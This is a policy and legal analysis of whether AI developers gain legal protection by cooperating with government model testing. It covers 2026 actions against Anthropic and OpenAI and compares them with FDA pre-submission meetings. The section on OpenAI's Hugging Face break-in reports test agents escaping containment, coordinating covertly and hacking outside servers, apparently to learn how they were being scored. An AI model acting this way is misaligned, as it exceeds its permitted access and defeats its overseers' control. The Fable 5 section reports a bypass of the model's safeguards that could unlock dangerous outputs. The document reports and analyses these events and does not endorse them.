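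This reply works for agencies but not for private lawsuits. In 2014 the Justice Department could describe its own practice because it decides which antitrust cases to bring. No federal official decides whether a hospital sues, so a law protecting developers from such suits could not be confirming an existing practice. OpenAI's request to Illinois is therefore good evidence that a testing agreement does not protect a developer from lawsuits by injured people, but much weaker evidence about whether agencies are lenient with cooperative developers.

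The lapses in the 2015 Act offer a rough test of how companies behave without written protection. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told Alger that some organisations stopped sharing entirely until the 2025 lapse ended. But Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Companies with established relationships seem to have trusted that nobody would punish them for continuing. They may also have expected Congress to renew the Act retroactively, as it did, so their behaviour does not show what they would do if they thought the protection had ended permanently.

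The developer would have to find a law that gave it immunity, so the hospital's lawyers would not need to cite the failure of SB 3444 as proof that developers have none in Illinois. Courts also usually give little weight to failed bills, because legislators can reject a bill for many reasons, including a belief that it is unnecessary.

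## What happened to developers whose models had been tested

No statute protects developers that submit their models for testing, so they depend on how officials and courts treat them afterwards. The first real evidence of that treatment came in 2026, when the federal government acted twice against Anthropic and California sued OpenAI. Both companies had agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models. No government evaluator's finding appears to have prompted any of these actions, but the companies' cooperation did not prevent them.

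### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon had used and tested Anthropic's models before it turned against the company. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Before a new version of Claude went onto a Pentagon system, the department and its cloud providers tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. They were a customer's checks on a product, separate from CAISI's evaluations, but they raise the same question of how much a clean result protects a developer later.

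The two sides fell out over contract terms. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not safe for either use. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to drop its restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers too dangerous to use. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which is meant for suppliers the country cannot do without, to compel Anthropic to provide its services.

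Anthropic refused publicly. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon completed the formal designation the following week, under a law that Congress passed to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Other agencies began to comply within days, including offices of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

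Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. The government's entire rationale was contained in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that Claude was a "black box" that might contain backdoors, and that Anthropic could alter or disable it during a war. In court, the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model already running on Pentagon systems and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

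The Pentagon's own testing became one of Anthropic's better arguments. The judge noted that the government had not explained in its record why tests before deployment would miss hidden biases. The government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it did not claim to have found any malicious software in its audits of Claude. The judge also pointed out that, within weeks of calling the company a threat, the White House and several agencies were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with advanced hacking ability. The judge concluded that officials did not genuinely fear sabotage and had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them.

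Anthropic used its clean record to show that the official reason was implausible. It did not need estoppel for this, because it was not claiming that the record entitled it to a contract. The argument works only against an agency whose stated reason conflicts with its own tests. If the Pentagon's testers had once found something resembling a backdoor, the record would have helped the government. The judge also said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, so the protection was limited.

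The government later used some of its ordinary dealings with Anthropic against the company. One complaint in the memo was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. The government's lawyers also repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the normal commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The judge gave neither complaint much weight, but a developer that talks openly with evaluators about what its model gets wrong has to expect that someone may later quote the conversation.

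Another court then ruled for the Pentagon. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a national-security risk.

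Anthropic said it was considering further review. Unless it wins, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Years of clearances and testing helped Anthropic defeat the broadest version of the ban, which would have cut it off from customers with no connection to the military, but it still lost the Pentagon as a customer.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

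The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 is closer to the hospital case, because it concerned a newly released model that government evaluators had helped to test. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software.

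According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of the abilities the safeguards are meant to block. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

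On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and provides much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The 90 minutes that Protect Democracy and others cite was the deadline given in the 1 p.m. call, and the shutdown took most of the day.

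The letter barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic cited the joint testing in its public statement that day. The government's side criticised the company's response to Amazon's report. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei had declined. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

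The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models would do without a bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Amazon's researchers had obtained working attack code for one flaw, and that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, but she has no obvious stake in the dispute.

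Whoever was right about the bypass, testing did little to protect Anthropic. On the officials' account, a good testing record before release does not protect a company that refuses a request afterwards. If Anthropic's account is right, a day of worried phone calls from other companies outweighed thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic had told the government what it planned to do, let officials test the safeguards, and heard no objection. The case was therefore a strong test of whether cooperation creates an implied safe harbor, and any protection lasted only three days.

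It is not certain that officials stayed silent before the launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official, via Axios, as saying the administration had "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models", which could mean officials objected in advance. But according to Axios' fuller account, officials tried to get the model withdrawn on the Friday, when it had been public for three days.

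### The legal basis for the order

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the department cited its powers to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to control items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used export law to control access to an AI model.

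The bureau that runs export controls had taken the position, in advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that giving someone remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. Companies had relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. They are far better grounds for claiming regulatory reliance than a CAISI test result, because the bureau that later acted had written and published them, but they still did not prevent the order. A defence based on fair notice would have helped Anthropic little, since the letter did not fine the company for past conduct.

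In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He thought the case was strongest for controlling a model's weights, the numbers that would let someone run their own copy, but ordinary users never receive those. He thought the law might also reach particular dangerous outputs, such as instructions for an attack. A ban on all foreign access would be justified only if the safeguards could not be trusted to block such outputs, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could be.

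A more sceptical essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The essay argues that if handing over the program itself does not count as a release, it is hard to see why letting someone use a model should.

In Rozenshtein's view, evidence from testing could have mattered a great deal in court, because a judge deciding whether to trust the safeguards would have wanted to see what the government's own evaluators had found. That hearing never took place, and the lawsuit that followed came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. The company makes litigation software, used Fable 5 to run its platform and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the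 model and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law. Legion sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a judge with little to decide.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

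In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards, which another part of its department had considered too weak to leave in use.

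Only Anthropic has made CAISI's opinion public. A few days after President Trump's June 2 executive order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. A developer with a good result may therefore have to announce it without the evaluator's confirmation, when people have most reason to doubt the developer's word.

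The return of the models came with conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

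Anthropic published its own, longer list. The company would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the evaluators, and supply computing power for government testing. It would also share its reports on malicious users with officials before publishing them. Much of this extended what the company had been doing voluntarily for nearly two years. After June, though, Lutnick could bring back the export controls if the company failed to cooperate.

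Officials talked as if cooperation had earned Anthropic its reprieve. An administration source told Axios that the company "has worked positively with the government" (*Scoop*, 2026). Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

But the government had other reasons to settle. Rozenshtein expected both sides to want a quick end to the dispute, because a long ban on a leading model could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic had also fixed the problem that Amazon reported. Its existing relationship with CAISI probably made the fix quicker to check, since the evaluators did not have to start from scratch. That is a benefit of having cooperated, but a small one compared with losing the company's best product for 18 days.

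### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It showed the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government wanted time for safety evaluations before the wide release. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI and the government negotiated a private agreement, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they think is true but cannot yet prove.

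OpenAI avoided a letter like Anthropic's, and its customers did not lose a product they were already using. It still had to delay its full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The officials' request was also difficult to refuse, because they had shut down a competitor's model two weeks earlier.

OpenAI may have avoided an order because its model was weaker, rather than because it agreed early. An administration official told Axios that other developers' models were not national-security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. The official added that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, which suggests that a more cooperative company with an equally capable model would also have faced some restrictions.

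### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 of them took part in the attack. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report explaining why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions.

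California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's central claim is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

OpenAI's agreement with CAISI is a weak answer to that claim. An evaluator who measures how well a model can hack isn't checking whether the developer's own test environment is secure, and the harm here happened before any release that a government review could have considered. A high score on a government hacking test could even help the state, because if OpenAI knew its agents were good at breaking into servers, it could more easily have foreseen that they might break into one.

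OpenAI's frankness after the break-in creates a similar difficulty. Courts usually admit a company's account of what went wrong more readily than evidence of its later repairs. Anyone who sues over the break-in can use the 37 pages in which OpenAI explains how its own safeguards failed. Still, Hugging Face and its users already knew about the attack, so silence would have given OpenAI little protection and would have looked worse to a jury.

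There is no public sign of a federal order against OpenAI like the one Anthropic received in June. Legal limits, and not just leniency, could explain this. Export-control law concerns what foreigners can obtain, so it is poorly suited to a break-in by a developer's own agents. Most computer crimes also require someone to have acted intentionally, and METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

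### Disclosures that brought officials in

Two further episodes began when companies told the authorities or the public something they could have tried to keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

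Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If the Commission acts anyway, the companies' cooperation with American evaluators gives them no rights before it. Having signed the EU's code of practice may help them more, since it could reduce a fine.

In the other episode, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing unreleased models when each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect internet traffic. Both told the US government before announcing the findings. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement of December 5 did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their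 models.

Nobody has accused either company of wrongdoing over the cryptography findings, and telling the government first was the responsible thing to do. But disclosure led to a request that they give officials more control over their research. Such requests may be a more realistic worry for developers than fines, because the more useful a developer's information is to the government, the more closely the government will want to be involved in the work that produced it.

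### Signs of favour

Anthropic also received favourable treatment in 2026, some of it while the Pentagon was calling the company a danger. According to the San Francisco court, Amodei had "productive and constructive" discussions with senior White House officials about Mythos on April 17. News reports around that time said that the White House budget office was drawing up rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

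Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company, and had spent its own money helping to secure critical software. This openness probably helped its standing with the government. But the agencies also wanted the model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. An equally open company with an ordinary model might have been invited to the White House less often.

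The government also does a developer a favour when it approves trusted partners, because the developer can then supply selected customers before it can sell to everyone. When Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, the first organisations to receive it were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Protect Democracy complains that neither their names nor the criteria for choosing them are public. Without that information, it is impossible to tell whether officials give cooperative developers faster or more generous approvals, and a developer that thinks it deserved better cannot compare its treatment with that of others.

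Developers can also take part in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that four agencies launched on July 14. The White House said the clearinghouse had already begun collecting flaws and ranking them by urgency, but did not say which companies had joined or on what terms. Anthropic had promised to participate as part of its June agreement with the government. Developers have stronger legal protection here than in any other form of cooperation with officials, because of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, but even that protection is not very secure. A senior official said at the launch that unless Congress renewed the Act, "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

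Rozenshtein noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans to impose export controls on other developers' models with hacking abilities comparable to those of Anthropic's models. This is the clearest case of non-enforcement. If the models were comparable, their developers received better treatment than Anthropic for reasons unrelated to what the models could do. Cooperation with testing is unlikely to be the reason, since Anthropic had also cooperated. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is a more obvious reason. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to throw the company out.

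### The cases side by side

| Event | What officials had seen beforehand | What prompted the action | Who acted, and how | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Results of the Pentagon's own tests of Claude | Dispute over contract terms | The president and the Defense Secretary, through a government-wide ban and two supply-chain laws | One court struck down the ban and one designation; another court upheld the other designation |
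| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Joint tests of Fable's safeguards before launch | Amazon's report of a bypass | Commerce Department, under export-control law | Controls lifted after 18 days, with conditions |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A preview of the model's abilities | Concern about its release | Federal officials, by request | OpenAI released it to partners first and delayed the public launch |
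| Break-in at Hugging Face | No government test of the agents reported | Attack by agents in OpenAI's internal tests | California, by lawsuit | Suit filed on November 16 |
| European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' own disclosures | Agents that escaped from test environments | European Commission, under the AI Act | Formal investigations reportedly planned |
| Cryptography findings | The companies' own disclosures | Weaknesses found by unreleased models | NSA, by reported request | The companies have announced no pause |

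### Why these cases settle so little

All the leading American developers now let the government test their models, so it is impossible to find out whether cooperation protects them by comparing them with developers that refuse. Meta came closest to holding out in June, when the White House was still urging it to submit its models, but one company's experience over a few weeks proves very little. By August Meta was present when officials went through the new framework.

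Comparing the cooperative developers with each other does not help much either. Anthropic cooperated extensively and was treated the most harshly, but it also had the model that worried officials most, and it had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms just as OpenAI was announcing a Pentagon deal. Any of these differences could explain why the government treated the two companies differently, so the comparison does not show that cooperation makes things worse.

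Leniency is also much harder to observe than punishment. When the Commerce Department restricts a model, it sends a letter, customers lose access and somebody sues. If an official responds to a worrying test result with only a telephone call, the public normally never hears about it, because neither the official nor the developer has a reason to publicise it. It is therefore unclear how many such calls officials made in 2026, if any.

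Much of what outsiders know about the suspension of Anthropic's models comes from the two sides of the dispute, often speaking anonymously. Anthropic wanted to appear to have done everything the government asked, and officials wanted to appear to have tried everything else first. The records that could settle the matter, such as those showing what CAISI found before the launch and whether anyone in the government raised a concern about it, remain in government and company files.

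## What drug and device makers get from meeting the FDA early

AI developers and government testers have worked together formally only since 2024, and most of their records are secret. Drug and device makers have shown unfinished products to officials for much longer. Since at least 1987, federal rules have encouraged drug makers to meet the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) while planning their trials, and the FDA has set out in writing how far they can rely on what it tells them. It has kept nearly all of its strongest written commitments. A few companies have still lost a great deal because the FDA withdrew a commitment or because they had relied on something weaker.

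### How a meeting works

A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases before applying to sell it. Phase 1 mostly checks safety in a small group. Phase 2 looks for the right dose and early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 consists of large, expensive trials meant to prove the drug works. A badly designed Phase 3 trial can waste several years, so companies particularly want the FDA's opinion just before they start one.

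In guidance issued in August, the FDA (2026) describes six types of meeting for makers of drugs and of biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies.

| Type | When a company uses it | FDA's target for holding it, in days from the request |
|---|---|---|
| A | A stalled programme or an important safety issue | 30 |
| B | Milestones, such as the run-up to the first human trial or to an application | 60 |
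| B (end of phase) | After Phase 2, and sometimes after Phase 1, to plan the next trials | 70 |
| C | Anything the other types do not cover | 75 |
| D | One or two narrow topics | 50 |
| INTERACT | Novel products at a very early stage | 75 |

The company begins by sending a written request that lists its questions. The FDA recommends no more than ten, and counts questions 1a, 1b and 1c as three. The company also sends a briefing package that summarises the results so far and describes the proposed trials. For an end-of-phase-2 meeting, the package must arrive 50 days ahead. The FDA asks companies to raise known difficulties themselves, such as a plan that relies on a single study.

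FDA staff discuss the package and send preliminary answers a few days before the meeting. A company that is satisfied with these can ask to cancel the meeting, and the answers then become the official record. Otherwise the two sides meet, and an FDA official chairs the meeting. At the end, the company usually sums up what it thinks they agreed, so that FDA staff can correct any misunderstanding.

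The FDA forbids anyone to record the meeting, and it writes the official minutes itself. It sends them to the company within 30 days, with the agreements and disagreements in bullet points. A company that remembers the discussion differently can object, but the FDA decides whether to change the minutes.

Device makers have a similar process called a Pre-Submission, which is voluntary and free. The company describes its device, asks its questions, and chooses either written feedback alone or written feedback followed by a meeting. The company drafts the minutes of any meeting, and the FDA edits them. The FDA says it does not intend to change its feedback unless the company's information changes or new science raises an important issue about safety or effectiveness.

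Drug makers send the FDA several thousand meeting requests a year, according to its performance reports, and under its current device-fee agreement with industry, the agency plans for more than 4,000 Pre-Submissions a year. CAISI, by comparison, had done about 40 evaluations in total as of May 2026. A drug company can ask its consultants how the FDA has treated dozens of similar products, while an AI developer has very few other companies to ask, most of them competitors.

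### How far the FDA's statements bind it

If an FDA reviewer tells a company on the phone that its trial design looks good, that advice does not bind the agency. Under *§ 10.85 Advisory opinions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, it "represents the best judgment of that employee at that time." Written advice is not binding either, unless the FDA issued it under one of a few formal procedures.

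Published guidance carries slightly more weight. It doesn't legally bind the FDA either, but the FDA's own rules let employees depart from it only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence".

An end-of-phase-2 meeting gives a company firmer assurance. eCFR's *§ 312.47 Meetings* requires the FDA to record in its minutes any agreement on the plan for Phase 3. Studies that follow the agreement "shall be presumed to be sufficient in objective and design" for approval, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. The presumption covers only the trials' objective and design, so the FDA can reject the drug without breaking the agreement if the trials show that it doesn't work.

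The special protocol assessment is even stronger because it rests on a 1997 federal statute. A company sends the FDA the complete plan for a trial before it begins, and the FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If the FDA agrees, it confirms in writing that the critical elements, such as the choice of patients, the dose and the measure of success, are good enough to support approval. Once the trial starts, the FDA may not change the agreement unless the company consents in writing or the director of the reviewing division finds a "substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" of the drug. Device makers can get a similar binding agreement on a clinical study plan.

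That exception is wide. The FDA's guidance, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), gives examples that include new safety concerns, data that cast doubt on the agreed measure of success, and a "paradigm shift" in how doctors diagnose or treat the disease. Officials may also invoke the exception without new data if they reconsider what existing evidence means. BIO (2016), a trade group for biotechnology companies, had asked the FDA to explain the exception more fully so that companies could judge what an agreement was worth. After the FDA revised the guidance, FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* pointed out that the agency can withdraw an agreement even when the company has run the trial as planned and the trial has succeeded.

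The FDA also lists misstatements and omissions by the company as grounds for withdrawing its answer. This gives companies a good reason to be candid, since one that hides a weak point in its plan can't count on keeping a favourable answer.

The FDA rarely uses the exception. Its main drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. The risk for a company whose trial succeeds is probably higher than that figure suggests, because many trials fail or stop early, which leaves the FDA little reason to rescind. Before rescinding an agreement, the division director must notify the company in writing, give reasons and offer a meeting. The company can meet the director again after the decision and then appeal to more senior officials.

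A formal advisory opinion is the most protective document. It "obligates the agency to follow it until it is amended or revoked", and until then the FDA's commissioner may not recommend legal action against anyone for doing what the opinion allows. Only the commissioner can make an exception, for an immediate and significant danger to health. If the FDA later revokes the opinion, it will normally still accept what people did while the opinion was in force. The applicant must certify that it has included all the relevant information it knows of, even what hurts its case.

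An AI developer that wanted to rely on what a federal agency told it would want a letter much like this one. But the FDA can refuse to give an opinion on a particular product if it raises no broader policy question, so most companies can't get one for their own drug. The FDA once proposed to stop treating these opinions as binding. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, manufacturers' associations objected that this would make the opinions "as meaningless as oral advice" from a single employee in the field. As of July 2026, the regulation still made them binding.

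These commitments bind only the FDA. A manufacturer sued by an injured patient still needs preemption, which comes from the product's approval rather than from the FDA's earlier advice.

### Amarin's fish-oil drug

The best-known case of the FDA withdrawing a special protocol assessment involved Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug made by Amarin. In 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted to sell it to a much larger group, people with moderately high triglycerides who were already taking statins. In 2009 the FDA had agreed to the design of ANCHOR, a trial to test whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides in these patients. The drug did lower them, and Amarin applied for approval of the wider use.

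In October 2013, a committee of outside experts voted nine to two against the wider use. The FDA rescinded the agreement within two weeks because, since ANCHOR had begun, large trials of other drugs that lower triglycerides had failed to show that adding them to statins prevented heart attacks. Doctors care about moderately high triglycerides mainly because of heart disease, so the FDA no longer thought lowering them was enough to show the drug would help anyone.

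Amarin argued that those trials had tested different drugs and that it had delivered the result the FDA had asked for. It appealed within the agency and lost. In 2015, a federal judge in New York ruled on free-speech grounds that the company could give doctors truthful information about the unapproved use, but the ruling did not restore the agreement.

Amarin had meanwhile been running a trial of more than 8,000 people that counted heart attacks and strokes directly. In 2018 it reported that Vascepa had cut the risk of serious cardiovascular events by about a quarter, and the FDA approved the drug to reduce that risk in December 2019. Amarin could say it had been right about the drug. But the benefit was larger than the fall in triglycerides seemed to explain, so the FDA may also have been right that triglycerides were a poor measure of the drug's benefit.

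Amarin's case shows that even a statutory promise gives a company little protection when the science changes. But Amarin knew the grounds on which the FDA could withdraw, and it received a written explanation and a chance to appeal. Anthropic had neither a promise nor a comparable process when the Commerce Department suspended its models.

### uniQure's gene therapy

uniQure, a gene-therapy company, relied on a weaker kind of agreement. Its treatment, AMT-130, is for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder that no approved drug slows down. Surgeons inject it directly into the brain. The company gave it to a few dozen people in early trials and compared them with similar patients from Enroll-HD, a study that follows people with the disease without treating them. Researchers call a comparison group from outside the trial an external control.

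UniQure met the FDA in November 2024. It then announced that officials had agreed these trials could be the primary basis for an application, so it would not need another trial before applying, as BioSpace's *UniQure Clears Path to Accelerated Approval for Huntington's Gene Therapy* reported. In July 2025, according to an investors' complaint filed by the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, chief executive Matt Kapusta dismissed the idea that senior FDA officials might go back on the agreement and told investors the company had "very clear and unambiguous feedback". In September, uniQure reported that the high dose had slowed the disease by 75% over three years.

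On November 3, 2025, uniQure announced that the FDA "no longer agrees" that the data would be adequate. Kapusta called this a "drastic change" from the 2024 guidance, in a statement reported by NeurologyLive (2025). The share price fell from $67.49 at the previous Friday's close to just over $26 at the open, according to BioSpace's *FDA Does 'About-Face' on UniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy*. The official minutes arrived a month later and were consistent with the company's announcement, according to BioSpace's *FDA Minutes Confirm Challenging Path Ahead for UniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy*.

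uniQure asked for another meeting, which took place on January 30, 2026. It lost again. A letter to patients, which the British charity Huntington's Disease Association's *UniQure has released an announcement about their progress with the FDA* (2026) reproduced, explained that the FDA strongly recommended a new Phase III trial in which some patients would have sham surgery. By early March the shares had closed as low as $9.04.

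The FDA had serious scientific reasons. Patients who know they have had brain surgery may feel and perform better for a while whether or not the treatment works, and the people in Enroll-HD had no such operation. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial* reports that a senior official, speaking anonymously, called the external comparison unfair for this reason. In its early research, uniQure had also given ten American patients sham surgery. The official called an earlier study "stone-cold negative" and the therapy a failed product, according to Bloomberg Law's *UniQure Huntington Drug a Failed Product, FDA Official Says* (2026).

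uniQure objected that a sham operation would be hard to justify ethically. Its chief medical officer said that patients would spend hours under anaesthetic while surgeons drilled partway into their skulls, and might then decline for two or three years before learning that they had received nothing. The FDA disputed this description. The same official said that it had asked only for anaesthesia and "one to three nicks in the scalp", as quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2026).

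### Whether the FDA had promised anything

The two sides also disagreed about what the FDA had said in 2024. In BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*, the senior official says the FDA asked for a control group inside the trial from the beginning, and that staff searched for written evidence of a promise and found none. AgencyIQ's *UniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands* cites press reports that the official accused uniQure of lying about its dealings with the agency.

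The phrase "no longer agrees" suggests that the FDA had once agreed, but it reached the public through uniQure's press release. Both sides could also be describing the same conversation. uniQure has written that the comparison "may serve as the primary basis" for an application. An official who said that would have accepted a type of evidence without promising that the evidence would be good enough. A company with a treatment to sell and investors waiting could easily take it as a promise. The minutes of the 2024 meeting would be the best evidence of what officials said, but neither side appears to have published them.

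uniQure could hardly have got a stronger commitment for these trials. The FDA does not accept requests for special protocol assessments once a trial has begun, and uniQure's patients had started treatment years before. It could have asked the FDA to confirm in writing, in so many words, that an external control would be adequate if the results were positive. The FDA might well have refused, which would have been useful to know before telling investors that its feedback was unambiguous.

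Those statements to investors created a separate legal risk. Fierce Biotech's *Pressure builds as back-and-forth between uniQure and FDA intensifies* reported in March that one law firm was bringing a class action for people who had bought the shares in the autumn of 2025 and that another was investigating. uniQure's investors complain that it exaggerated the FDA's support, whereas those in the *Sanofi* case complained that the company had kept quiet about the FDA's doubts. A listed AI developer could invite the same complaint as uniQure by telling investors that CAISI was happy with its new model.

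### How the FDA changed its mind again

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre responsible for gene therapies, then left the agency. On June 17, 2026, uniQure (2026) announced that the FDA would now accept the three-year analysis as the primary basis for an application. The FDA would also consider letting the company compare AMT-130 with ordinary care, instead of sham surgery, in the larger trial it must run to confirm the result. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, called the FDA's change of position "another regulatory U-turn" following the two departures.

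No new trial result between March and June seems to explain the reversal. The three-year data and the external control were the same. The simplest explanation is that the new leaders were willing to accept weaker evidence for a fatal disease with no other treatment, which is a defensible view. If so, who the officials were mattered more to uniQure than anything in its meeting minutes.

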